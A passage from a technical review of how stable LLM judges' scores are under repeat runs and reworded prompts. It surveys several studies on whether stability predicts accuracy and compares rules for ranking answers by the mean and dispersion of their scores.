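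*The Coin Flip Judge?* measures repeat noise in more detail. Besides scoring single answers, its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two answers to each of the 29 questions 50 times, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. Each judge had eight questions on which more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority, and at least eight on which all 50 verdicts agreed. The trials also shuffled the order of the two answers, so part of the variation reflects a preference for one position. At a temperature of 0, the share of verdicts against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

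The study then tried a second prompt on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per prompt. The majority winner changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question combinations. The paper estimates that a majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 runs about 97% of the time, so chance alone would probably have changed only one or two winners. But 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording of the first.

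### The wording effect after subtracting noise

The current version of Bellibatlu's *JudgeSense* tests 25 judges from eight vendors on 880 items. The judges mark 250 statements as accurate or inaccurate, rate 250 summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant passage in 250 pairs, and pick the better response in 130 pairs. All but one judge ran at a temperature of 0. ΔJSS is the agreement between wordings minus the agreement between repeat runs. The table gives the average ΔJSS for the judges that were consistent enough on repeat runs for it to be interpretable.

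| Task | Judges | Average ΔJSS | 95% interval, resampling source texts | 95% interval, grouping judges by vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | −0.191 to −0.167 | −0.248 to −0.114 |
| Factual accuracy | 24 | −0.057 | −0.067 to −0.049 | −0.085 to −0.029 |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | −0.066 to −0.040 | −0.074 to −0.016 |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | −0.046 to −0.030 | −0.058 to −0.010 |

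The narrower intervals describe how much the result might change with other documents and questions but the same judges. They centre on slightly different averages, such as −0.052 for preference. The wider intervals follow from Bellibatlu's standard errors, which treat models from one vendor as related, and are the better guide to what a judge from another vendor might do.

Grouping the judges by vendor matters because seven of the 25 come from Alibaba. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so seven similar results from Alibaba are weaker evidence than similar results from seven companies. With this grouping, rewording still lowers agreement on all four tasks. Bellibatlu treats 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Coherence and factual accuracy pass the test for a loss larger than that, but preference and relevance do not. All four would have passed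 if the 25 judges had been treated as independent.

Rating coherence is the least stable task partly because its scale has four boundaries that a small shift can cross, while a yes/no verdict has only one. Merging the ratings into high and low reduces the loss to 0.074, which is about 1.3 times the loss for factual accuracy instead of three times.

The remaining difference may come from the task. Coherence has no clear standard of correctness, and the human scores in the benchmark are rounded averages of three experts' ratings. The most accurate judge matched these scores on 45% of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 35%. The judges' ratings usually changed little between wordings, though. The median judge gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 76% of summaries, and its weighted kappa, which counts a one-point change as a minor disagreement, was 0.82.

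Bellibatlu also warns that the small losses on tasks with two possible replies may be partly due to the format, since a judge's confidence in a yes can fall sharply without changing its verdict.

The judges differed greatly. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.180, almost exactly the average. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the losses on relevance were 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036. Most of the 25 judges are small or mid-sized, and none comes from OpenAI, so the averages are weak evidence about the most capable models.

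Both this study and that of Subasic and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature near 0. In *JudgeSense*, the model gave the same verdict on factual accuracy under both wordings for 95.2% of statements. Half of the statements are accurate, so if about half of the model's verdicts were yes, that agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90. On the yes/no questions about dialogue, the model's kappa across wordings was between 0.21 and 0.44.

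The choice of model therefore can't explain why the two studies differ so much. The questions are probably part of the reason, because whether a statement is accurate is a more definite question than whether a dialogue response is interesting. A skewed mix of verdicts may also have lowered the dialogue figures, and *JudgeSense* applies stricter checks to its templates.

### Studies that find little effect

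In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts which of ten judge models will be most reliable for each text and averages their scores. To test its robustness, they had the judges rate the completeness of summaries from 1 to 5 with a second prompt that left out the list of valid scores. About 30% of the scores changed by one point. They conclude that the system is highly robust, partly because it selected nearly the same judges with the second prompt.

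The scores themselves moved about as much as in *JudgeSense*, where the median judge changed 24% of its coherence ratings. If 30% of the scores differ by one point and the rest are identical, the variance between the two prompts averages 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Li and colleagues did not rerun the original prompt, so some of this variation may be noise that would appear even without rewording.

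Their other evidence of robustness is that agreement with human graders barely changed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the scores from the two prompts either both matched the human score or both differed from it for 439 of 495 summaries. This measure misses some score changes. If the human score is 3 and the judge's score falls from 5 to 4, neither score matches, so the summary counts as unchanged.

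Two prompts can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual answers. If each prompt is off by a point on a fifth of the answers, but not the same fifth, their overall agreement with human graders will be about the same, although they score many answers differently. The results of Subasic and colleagues fit this pattern. On three datasets with human scores, the original prompt's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, and those from the best of the five wordings at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49.

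In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of stability. They had GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems with three prompts: their own, which used a scale from 1 to 10, a proof-grading prompt with a scale from 0 to 7, and one that asked only whether the solution was correct. For each prompt, they averaged each solution's scores over 64 calls, then compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the ordinary correlation to ranks instead of scores. The correlations were between 0.912 and 0.961, even though the prompts differed far more than rephrasings do.

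This result depends on the averaging, the use of ranks, and the solutions. Averaging 64 calls removes nearly all the noise between repeated calls. Ranks ignore severity, so a prompt that lowers every score doesn't change them. The solutions also varied widely in quality, since each problem had one solution by an expert, four correct solutions by language models, and five incorrect ones.

The relative coefficient from generalizability theory, introduced earlier, shows how much these conditions matter. When a single prompt is used, the coefficient equals the expected correlation between the scores from two wordings of the prompt. Suppose the variance between answers is 9, the interaction variance is 0.3 and the repeat variance is 3. With 64 runs per prompt, the correlation is 0.96. With one run, it is 0.73, although the effect of the wording is the same. If the answers were closer in quality,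 with a variance of 0.5, the correlation would be only 0.59 with 64 runs.

The high correlations in Son and colleagues' test suggest that the interaction between prompt and solution was small compared with the differences between solutions. They don't imply that one call with one prompt would give a reliable score, or that the judge ranked the solutions correctly. With Son and colleagues' own prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored a correct solution above an incorrect one only about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

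*Knowledge without Wisdom* (March 2026) uses generalizability theory to compare prompts. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The study squared the differences between the standardised ratings and a standardised measure of how much the teachers' pupils had learned. It then estimated how much of the variation in these squared errors came from each source.

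The prompt by itself accounted for about 2% of the variation, and the combination of a particular model, prompt and transcript accounted for another 14%. No prompt was clearly worse across the board, but changing the prompt could make a given model's rating of a given lesson better or worse, an effect that the 2% doesn't include.

The 2% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%, because the study compared only a few prompts. These prompts were different prompting strategies, not rephrasings. Standardising the ratings may also have removed some of the differences in severity. The study's percentages concern errors in predicting how much pupils learn, not variance in scores, so they can't be compared directly with the results of rewording experiments.

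In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 12 templates to reword the questions given to the models under test, but kept the judge's instructions fixed for each benchmark. Their results therefore don't show how sensitive judges are to rewording of their own instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, four models kept much the same ranking across templates when an LLM judge marked their answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. When the researchers instead took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, the correlation was 0.30.

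They conclude that rigid scoring methods exaggerate how sensitive the tested models are to wording. The judge also had an easy task, since its prompt included the correct answer. Bellibatlu points out that replacing a rigid scoring method with a judge does not establish how sensitive the judge is to its own instructions.

### When rewording changes a ranking

Subasic and colleagues also tested whether rewording the judge prompt changes which model scores highest. One judge scored the answers of four models under five wordings, with 100 items per task. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

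Agreement between wordings ranged from perfect to near random. For everyday dialogues scored with the MT-Bench prompt, tau was 1.00, so the four models ranked in the same order under all five wordings. Tau was 0.83 and 0.80 for two other dialogue tasks and 0.64 for summaries. For the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it was 0.18, so a pair of models ranked in the same order under two wordings only about 59% of the time. On that task, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth.

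Oddly, the wordings agreed more on individual scores for correctness (average kappa 0.47) than for the MT-Bench prompt (0.28). Differences in severity could explain part of this, since they change the scores but not the ranking. The distance between the models also matters, because four strong models may answer nearly the same number of reading-comprehension questions correctly, and a few changed scores can then reorder them. The study doesn't report how far apart the models were, so this explanation is a guess.

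Rewording the judge's prompt is likely to reverse the ranking of two models only when their average scores are close. A wording's severity cancels when the judge scores both models under that wording, which leaves the interaction. Suppose the interaction variance is 0.5 and the interactions are independent from one answer to the next. With 100 answers per model, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation across wordings of √(2 × 0.5/100) = 0.1 points. Rewording could easily reverse a lead of 0.05 points but would almost never reverse a lead of 0.5 points.

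However, the interactions may not be independent. If a wording that stresses thoroughness raises the scores of all long answers, and one model writes longer answers than the other, that model gains the same advantage on every question, so adding more questions will not average it out. The evaluator can detect this effect by comparing the two models' averages under each wording, but can reduce it only by averaging over more wordings.

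## Whether stable scores are more accurate

Stability could be correlated with accuracy across judges or within a single judge. Judges whose scores change little when the prompt is rephrased might make fewer errors than other judges, which would help an evaluator choose a judge. A single judge might also be right more often on the answers that it scores similarly across rephrasings. Ranking answers by how much their scores vary makes sense only if the correlation holds within a single judge, and a correlation across judges does not establish that.

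Suppose judge A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across wordings for every answer and a typical error of 1 point, while judge B's figures are 1.5 and 2 points. Judge A is more stable and more accurate, but its standard deviation is the same for every answer, so it can't be used to tell which of judge A's scores to trust. Conversely, several judges could be equally stable and equally accurate overall, while each makes most of its errors on the answers whose scores vary most.

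### Comparing judges

Oesterheld ran the experiment with 398 reworded critiques, mentioned earlier, to see whether consistency could substitute for correctness in philosophy, where few questions have agreed answers. Language models produced the rewrites, Oesterheld approved each one by hand, and the judges scored each version 20 to 40 times. Because the judge's instructions stayed the same, the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of rephrasing judge prompts.

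Inconsistency was the noise-corrected squared gap between the two versions' average scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores across the dataset. Error was a weighted share of critique pairs that the judge put in the wrong order. Using a narrow part of the scale doesn't in itself increase error, so a judge whose scores all fall between 0.1 and 0.2 can still have an error of zero.

| What differed between the judges | Number of judges | Correlation of inconsistency with error | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
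| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, with one prompt for all | 32 | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Nano's prompt and temperature | 116 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Haiku 3's prompt and temperature | 105 | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.22 | 0.13 |

(The intervals come from the standard approximation for a correlation with that many judges.)

The correlation of 0.38 excludes Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which is not statistically significant. The rank correlation hardly changes, at 0.35, because ranks don't reflect how far the outlier lies from the rest. GPT-4.1 Nano was also an exception, since it is small and cheap but was among the most consistent models. Oesterheld takes this as a sign that the relationship can't be very strong.

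General ability may explain much of the correlation between stability and accuracy across models. More capable models are better at rating critiques, and their scores may also be more stable for reasons unrelated to judging. A reader who had studied consistency across reworded questions commented on the post that consistency clearly rises with ability, and that this probably confounds many of the results.

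The experiments with a single model avoid most of this problem. Oesterheld randomly combined expert-written instructions and examples into prompts, and drew the temperature at random from 0 to 1. For GPT-5 Nano, the more consistent configurations tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.24). Temperature probably doesn't explain this, since its correlations with error and with inconsistency were both insignificant and had opposite signs. For Haiku 3 the correlation was only 0.03, but the data are incomplete because the model was retired during the work. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11), so the results don't contradict each other.

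If consistency and accuracy are jointly normal with correlation r, the more consistent of two randomly chosen judges is also the more accurate with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 62% for a correlation of 0.38, 58% for 0.24 and 51% for 0.03. Better measurements might reveal a stronger link, because noise in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero. Oesterheld's estimates for individual GPT-5 Nano configurations were so uncertain that nearly all their confidence intervals overlapped. If half of the variance in each measure were noise, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.48.

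Two other studies compare judges by how consistent their scores are when they are given the same input repeatedly. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the scores with the average of nine human ratings.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
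| Correlation with human ratings | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from human ratings | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than the other judge's but further from the human ratings. Most of its error came from generally rating too high, which repetition can't reveal. The two judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.53) than either set did with the human ratings, so the judges probably shared some errors. The study shows that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still make large errors, but two judges are too few to show that consistent judges are usually worse.

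Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared 12 models on 534 items with yes/no labels, running each of three prompts five times at temperature 0. Gemma2 9B repeated its verdicts more consistently than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, although GPT-4o matched the human labels best under all three prompts. The differences in consistency were small, with at least 95.5% agreement between runs for every combination of model and prompt. They suggest that smaller models have less room to vary, or that larger ones retain more randomness at low temperatures. The rounding effects described earlier could also contribute when a model runs on a shared server. Biskupski and Kleber did not test rephrased prompts, so a judge that is more consistent across repeat runs might still be more sensitive to wording.

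### When one judge's verdicts change

For a verdict with two options, one of which is correct, simple arithmetic links stability to accuracy. If the judge picks different winners under two conditions, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so its accuracy on those items is exactly 50%. Suppose its overall accuracy is A and its verdict changes on a share f of the items. Its accuracy on the remaining items is then

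(A − f/2) / (1 − f).

This is above 50% whenever A is. Any judge that does better than chance is therefore more accurate on items where its verdict holds than on those where it changes. The size of the difference and the share of errors that fall on unstable items need to be measured.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a hosted judging service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. On 48 examples, JEV changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeat requests but changed four when the researchers paraphrased the rubric, and no other judge in the test changed more. With so few examples, the true rate of change under paraphrasing could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and four changes are too few to show what share of JEV's errors paraphrasing would expose.

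The test of answer order was much larger. JEV compared 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. Of these, 1,500 came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 came from JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to hard questions. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the two above them.

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
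| Verdict changes with the order | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Right in both orders | 90.8% | 74.0% |
| Wrong in both orders | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| Accuracy where the verdict holds | 94% | 83% |
| Share of all wrong verdicts that fall on changing pairs | 25% | 27% |

JEV was much more accurate on pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped, but about three quarters of its wrong verdicts were on pairs it got wrong in both orders. An evaluator who checked only the pairs with changed verdicts would miss those errors. This test changed the order rather than the wording, so rephrasing the prompt might expose a larger or smaller share of the errors.

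In the same data, stability and accuracy are only loosely related across judges. GPT-6 changed its verdict on 1.5% of the RewardBench pairs, less than half of JEV's rate, but both judges were right on 92.5% of them. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 changed 0.9% of its verdicts and was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% for JEV.

### Trying to talk the judge out of its verdict

An older method tests the judge with arguments for different verdicts instead of rewording its instructions. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) first had the judge write an argument for every possible verdict. They then had it read each argument in turn, recorded the probability it gave to every verdict each time, and averaged each verdict's probability over all the arguments. If exactly one average exceeded a threshold, and it belonged to the judge's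 original verdict, they labelled that verdict low-uncertainty.

Suppose a judge gives "truthful" a probability of 0.95 after reading the argument for it and 0.75 after reading the argument against it. The average is 0.85, so with a threshold of 0.8 the verdict counts as low-uncertainty. A judge that follows whichever argument it has just read might give 0.95 and 0.05, which average 0.5. The method takes n + n² requests for n possible verdicts, or 30 for a five-point scale.

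Llama-3-70B matched the human label on 91% of its low-uncertainty verdicts in TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, and on 50% of the others. For summaries rated from 1 to 5, the figures were 26% and 24%, so low uncertainty was almost useless as a sign of accuracy. On another dataset, all low-uncertainty verdicts from the three models in the study were right, but these made up less than 10% of the total. Wagner and colleagues searched for the best threshold separately for each dataset and model, and thresholds chosen this way usually perform worse on new data. The results suggest that verdicts that survive counterarguments are often more reliable, but a counterargument gives the judge something new to consider, which a rephrasing should not do.

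### Separating shared from judge-specific sensitivity

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel of judges has reached the wrong majority verdict from the judges' probabilities under the original conditions and under changed ones, such as a reversed answer order or a different rubric. The rubric changes go beyond rephrasing. Under the strict version, for example, a response with any material error should lose.

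The method works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge picks answer A. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and log-odds of 3 mean about 95%. For pair i, judge j and condition c, the model is

log-odds = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κ_jc + noise.

Here qᵢ is the panel's underlying preference between the two answers, aⱼ is how strongly judge j responds to it, and bⱼ is judge j's general tendency towards answer A. The term δ_c is the shift that condition c causes in the whole panel, and κ_jc is how far judge j departs from that shift.

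Shared sensitivity is the average change in probability that δ_c causes, and judge-specific sensitivity is the further change from κ_jc. Suppose a judge's log-odds are 0, reversing the order adds a shared shift of 0.5 for the whole panel, and this judge's departure from that shift is −0.3. The shared shift raises the probability from 50% to 62%, and the judge's departure lowers it to 55%, so the sensitivities are 0.12 and 0.07. If the log-odds start at 3, the same changes move the probability from 95.3% to 97.1% and then to 96.1%, so the sensitivities are only 0.02 and 0.01.

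As the example shows, a pair's sensitivity depends on how close the panel's preference is to a tie. Sensitivity in this sense predicts how unstable a pair should be, unlike dispersion, which measures how unstable its scores were. The shifts δ_c and κ_jc are averages estimated from other pairs, so two pairs with the same estimated preferences get the same sensitivity, even if the verdict on one changed under every condition and the verdict on the other never did. Any effect specific to one pair, the answer-by-prompt interaction, goes into the noise term.

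Ba and colleagues convert the two sensitivities into percentiles and keep the higher one. They combine it with two other percentiles, one for how close the panel's average probability is to 50% and one that rises when individual judges are uncertain or depart from what the rest of the panel would predict. If the three percentiles are u, v and w, the risk is

1 − [(1 − u)(1 − v)(1 − w)]^(1/3).

The evaluation uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column of the table uses only the uncertainty in the panel's average probability, without the model.

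| Benchmark | Test items | Conditions changed | AUROC of combined risk | AUROC of simple uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 3,465 | Order | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| LLMBar | 83 | Order and rubric | 0.654 | 0.623 |
| LLMEval² | 40 | Order and rubric | 0.632 | 0.553 |
| HaluEval | 4,000 | None | 0.732 | 0.728 |
| MMLU | 5,617 | None | 0.794 | 0.787 |

The combined risk predicts errors moderately well. On Chatbot Arena, the panel was wrong on 34% of items overall but only 20% of the half with the lowest risk. Ba and colleagues don't report separate results for shared sensitivity, judge-specific sensitivity or the other two parts, so the study doesn't show how well sensitivity alone predicts error. The improvement over simple uncertainty was larger on the three benchmarks with changed conditions, as one would expect if sensitivity helped. But two of those benchmarks have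 fewer than a hundred test items, and the method also improved slightly on the two benchmarks where it had no sensitivity data.

The most useful finding is that judges' probabilities under original and changed conditions help separate right from wrong verdicts even when the votes are identical. An evaluator who records only final scores loses this information. Ba and colleagues compared each item only with others that had the same vote pattern, such as four-to-one votes with the same dissenting judge. The combined risk still had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.610 for simple uncertainty.

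### When most wordings agree

Subasic and colleagues come closest to testing whether scores that agree across rephrasings are more accurate. On three datasets with public human ratings, they combined the scores from five prompt wordings in four ways and correlated the combined scores with the ratings.

| Rule for combining the five scores | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
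| Average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Score given by more than half of the wordings | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, but the average where no score has a majority | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

On all three datasets, the correlations are 0.01 to 0.09 higher with the majority requirement (third row) than with the average (first row), but the third row almost certainly leaves out the items without a majority, while the first row includes every item. The majority rule produces no score when the five wordings give, say, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Subasic and colleagues compare the rule to discarding items on which human annotators disagree, and they use the average for items without a majority only in the last row. The paper doesn't report how many items this removed from these datasets, but across all its tasks with more than two possible scores, a majority emerged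 in only 59% of cases.

The last row allows a fairer comparison with the average because it covers every item. Its correlation is higher than the average's on Upheld but lower on the other two datasets, so replacing the average with the majority score, where there is one, brings no consistent benefit. Even the gain on Upheld is uncertain, because the paper reports the same 95% interval, 0.48 to 0.62, for both rules.

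The comparison between the second and third rows is more informative about stability. When more than half of the wordings give an item the same score, that score is also the most common one, so both rules return it. The rules differ only in whether they include items without a majority. Leaving those items out raises the correlation by 0.16, 0.18 and 0.11, which is direct evidence that the scores on which rephrasings agree are closer to human ratings than the rest.

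The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, when there is no majority, the most common score may come from only two of the five wordings, which makes it a poor summary and exaggerates the difference. Second, the correlation depends on how varied the items are, as reliability coefficients do. Wordings may agree most often on very good and very bad answers, and keeping mainly those would raise the correlation even if the errors were just as large. Reporting the average error separately for items with and without a majority would avoid this second problem.

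The study also lacks a control in which the judge scores each item five times with a single prompt. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may partly reflect repeated judging rather than the variety of wordings. Near a temperature of 0, repeat runs would almost always agree, so they would identify few doubtful items. At a higher temperature, they might identify many of the same items as the rephrasings do. If so, an evaluator could skip writing and checking variants.

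### Dispersion and stated confidence

Asking judges how confident they are worked badly in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), although it uses far less compute than running several prompts. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with financial analysts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, and reported their confidence. The confidence values were tightly clustered, and two models agreed no better when both were highly confident.

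The study measured agreement between models, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the confident scores were wrong. Its results also don't support using disagreement between models as a substitute for measuring accuracy. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether this disagreement predicted later disagreement among analysts, analysts' forecast errors or unusual trading, and found no significant link. They conclude that much of the disagreement between models comes from the models themselves and not from ambiguity in the text. Every model received the same prompt, so the result may not hold for differences in scores across prompt wordings.

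Confidence was much more useful in the JEV study. GPT-6 had to state a probability for each verdict, and these probabilities separated its wrong verdicts from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. For JEV, which returns its probabilities directly, the figures were 0.88 and 0.75. The tasks may explain much of the contrast with the financial measures, because most of the pairs in these two benchmarks have an answer that a careful reader can recognise as better.

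For JEV, confidence also predicts errors better than a change of verdict does. On RewardBench, 25% of the wrong verdicts and 2% of the right ones fall on pairs where the verdict changes with the order. As a warning of error, a change of verdict therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.02)/2, or about 0.62, on RewardBench, and about 0.60 on JudgeBench. Two verdicts give only a yes/no warning, so testing more conditions, or measuring changes in probability instead of verdict, would probably predict errors better.

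JEV's verdict changed between the two orders on 95 pairs, and only three of these had a confidence of 0.9 or more in the original order. Testing both orders therefore added little information beyond the confidence scores. By contrast, 52% of the verdict changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70% of those for Qwen3.5 occurred at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

Li and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities from both orders made confidence a better guide to errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.91, and for Qwen3.5, whose AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but not for JEV, whose AUROC stayed at 0.86. Averaging can help because it lowers confidence when the two orders give conflicting results. If a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better in one order and a 5% chance in the other, it is very confident both times, but the average is 50%. Averaging over rephrasings should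 help in the same way when a judge is confident under each wording but prefers different answers.

A judge's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy when it lacks the information to check its answer. When JEV checked 200 general responses for made-up content without any reference, it agreed with 53.5% of the human labels, at an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence predicted its errors no better than guessing (AUROC 0.498). Confidence also predicted errors less well when the wrong answer was written more elaborately (AUROC 0.76) than when both answers had the same style (0.84). A preference for elaborate writing could persist across prompt rephrasings too, so score dispersion may also fail to predict errors on those items.

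### How strong the prediction is

The evidence that stability predicts accuracy is stronger when comparing one judge's verdicts than when comparing different judges. Across judges, the correlations range from near zero to 0.38, and some very stable models are poor judges. An evaluator would learn more from checking two judges against a small set of human grades than from comparing their consistency. A single judge's unstable verdicts are clearly less accurate than its stable ones, but JEV's results suggest that most errors can still occur among the stable verdicts. Evaluators therefore have more reason to re-examine unstable scores than to accept stable ones.

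None of these studies measures the standard deviation of each answer's scores across checked rephrasings and tests how well it predicts the size of the error. The consensus results of Subasic and colleagues come closest, but they divide answers into only two groups. A proper test would also need to run one prompt repeatedly, to see whether rewording adds anything beyond ordinary noise, and to compare answers with similar mean scores. Scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary, so if a judge is also more often right about excellent answers, a low standard deviation would seem to predict accuracy even if it added no information beyond the mean score.

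## Ranking answers by mean and dispersion

Unstable scores are wrong more often than stable ones, but they can be wrong by being too low or too high. Whether an evaluator should mark an answer down for an unstable score therefore depends on what the ranking is for. The example below uses invented scores for five rephrasings of the prompt, on a 1–10 scale.

| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
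| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.8 | 0.45 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8.2 | 1.64 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 |

B has the highest mean and the least stable scores, while C has the lowest mean and perfectly stable scores.

### Five ways to rank the same answers

The penalty weight λ sets how much a rule subtracts for dispersion. Any of the three answers can rank first, depending on the rule and on λ.

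| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean alone | 7.80 | 8.20 | 7.00 | B, A, C |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 7.58 | 7.38 | 7.00 | A, B, C |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 7.35 | 6.56 | 7.00 | A, C, B |
| Mean − 2 × standard deviation | 6.91 | 4.91 | 7.00 | C, A, B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 7.70 | 6.85 | 7.00 | A, C, B |
| Lowest score | 7 | 6 | 7 | A and C tie, then B |
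| One-sided 95% lower bound on the mean | 7.37 | 6.63 | 7.00 | A, C, B |

Ranking by the mean alone ignores dispersion. For example, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) scores each answer eight times with one prompt and picks the answer with the highest mean.

The rule mean − λ × standard deviation changes the order at three values of λ. B's mean is 0.4 higher than A's and its standard deviation is 1.20 higher, so A passes B at λ = 0.4/1.20, or about 0.33. C passes B at 0.73 and A at 1.79. An evaluator who picks λ = 1 because it is a round number therefore ranks B last.

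Subtracting λ × variance penalises large spreads more and small ones less than subtracting λ × standard deviation does. A passes B at a λ of only 0.16, but C doesn't pass A until λ reaches 4. These thresholds depend on the scoring scale. If the evaluator converts the scores to a range from 0 to 1, differences between means shrink by a factor of 9 and variances by a factor of 81, so A passes B at 1.44 instead of 0.16. Rescaling doesn't change the thresholds for the standard deviation penalty. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, define both penalties for reward models, which are trained to score answers.

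Ranking answers by their lowest score requires no λ, but that score comes from a single prompt and tends to fall as the evaluator adds prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five prompts and 1.87 below it with twenty. The rule is therefore a noisy version of a standard deviation penalty that grows with the number of prompts. The software package in *UQLM* (2025) reports the minimum of a panel's scores alongside the average and the median, so its users can apply this rule directly.

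The lower bound is mean − t × standard deviation/√k, where k is the number of prompts and t comes from a standard statistical table. For five prompts and a one-sided 95% bound, t is 2.13. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, with 1 in place of t, to choose among prompts for a task. They call it a heuristic, not a strict confidence bound, because they have so few scores per prompt. It gave higher accuracy than choosing by the mean in 6 of their 18 settings, lower accuracy in 4 and the same in 8.

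### Spread between prompts or uncertainty about the mean

With five prompts, the lower bound equals the mean minus 0.95 standard deviations, since 2.13/√5 is 0.95. The standard deviation and standard error penalties differ more as the number of prompts, k, grows. The standard deviation describes how much scores vary from prompt to prompt, and adding prompts only makes its estimate more precise. The standard error (standard deviation/√k) describes how far the mean over these prompts is likely to be from the mean over all possible rephrasings, and it shrinks as k grows.

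Suppose the means and standard deviations of A and B stay the same as the evaluator adds prompts. With 20 prompts, the lower bounds are 7.63 for A and 7.56 for B. With 80, they are 7.72 and 7.89, so B moves ahead. When answers are ranked by mean − standard deviation, A leads 7.35 to 6.56 at any number of prompts.

The standard error is usually the better choice for ranking answers by quality. People who read the answer never see the judge prompt, so a wide spread in scores matters to them only if it makes the answer's quality uncertain. The standard deviation is the better choice when a single score from an unknown wording will decide the outcome. For example, if an outside grader uses its own judge prompt and rejects anything below 7, A would pass under all five prompts in the table, and B would fail under one.

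Using the standard deviation as a warning of shared bias makes sense only if shared bias tends to be larger where dispersion is larger, which no study described so far has measured directly. Some evaluators might prefer it for this purpose because, like shared bias, it doesn't shrink with more prompts.

The standard error should include repeat noise, since noise in each score makes the mean less certain. But an evaluator who wants the standard deviation to measure sensitivity to wording should subtract that noise first.

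### Shrinkage

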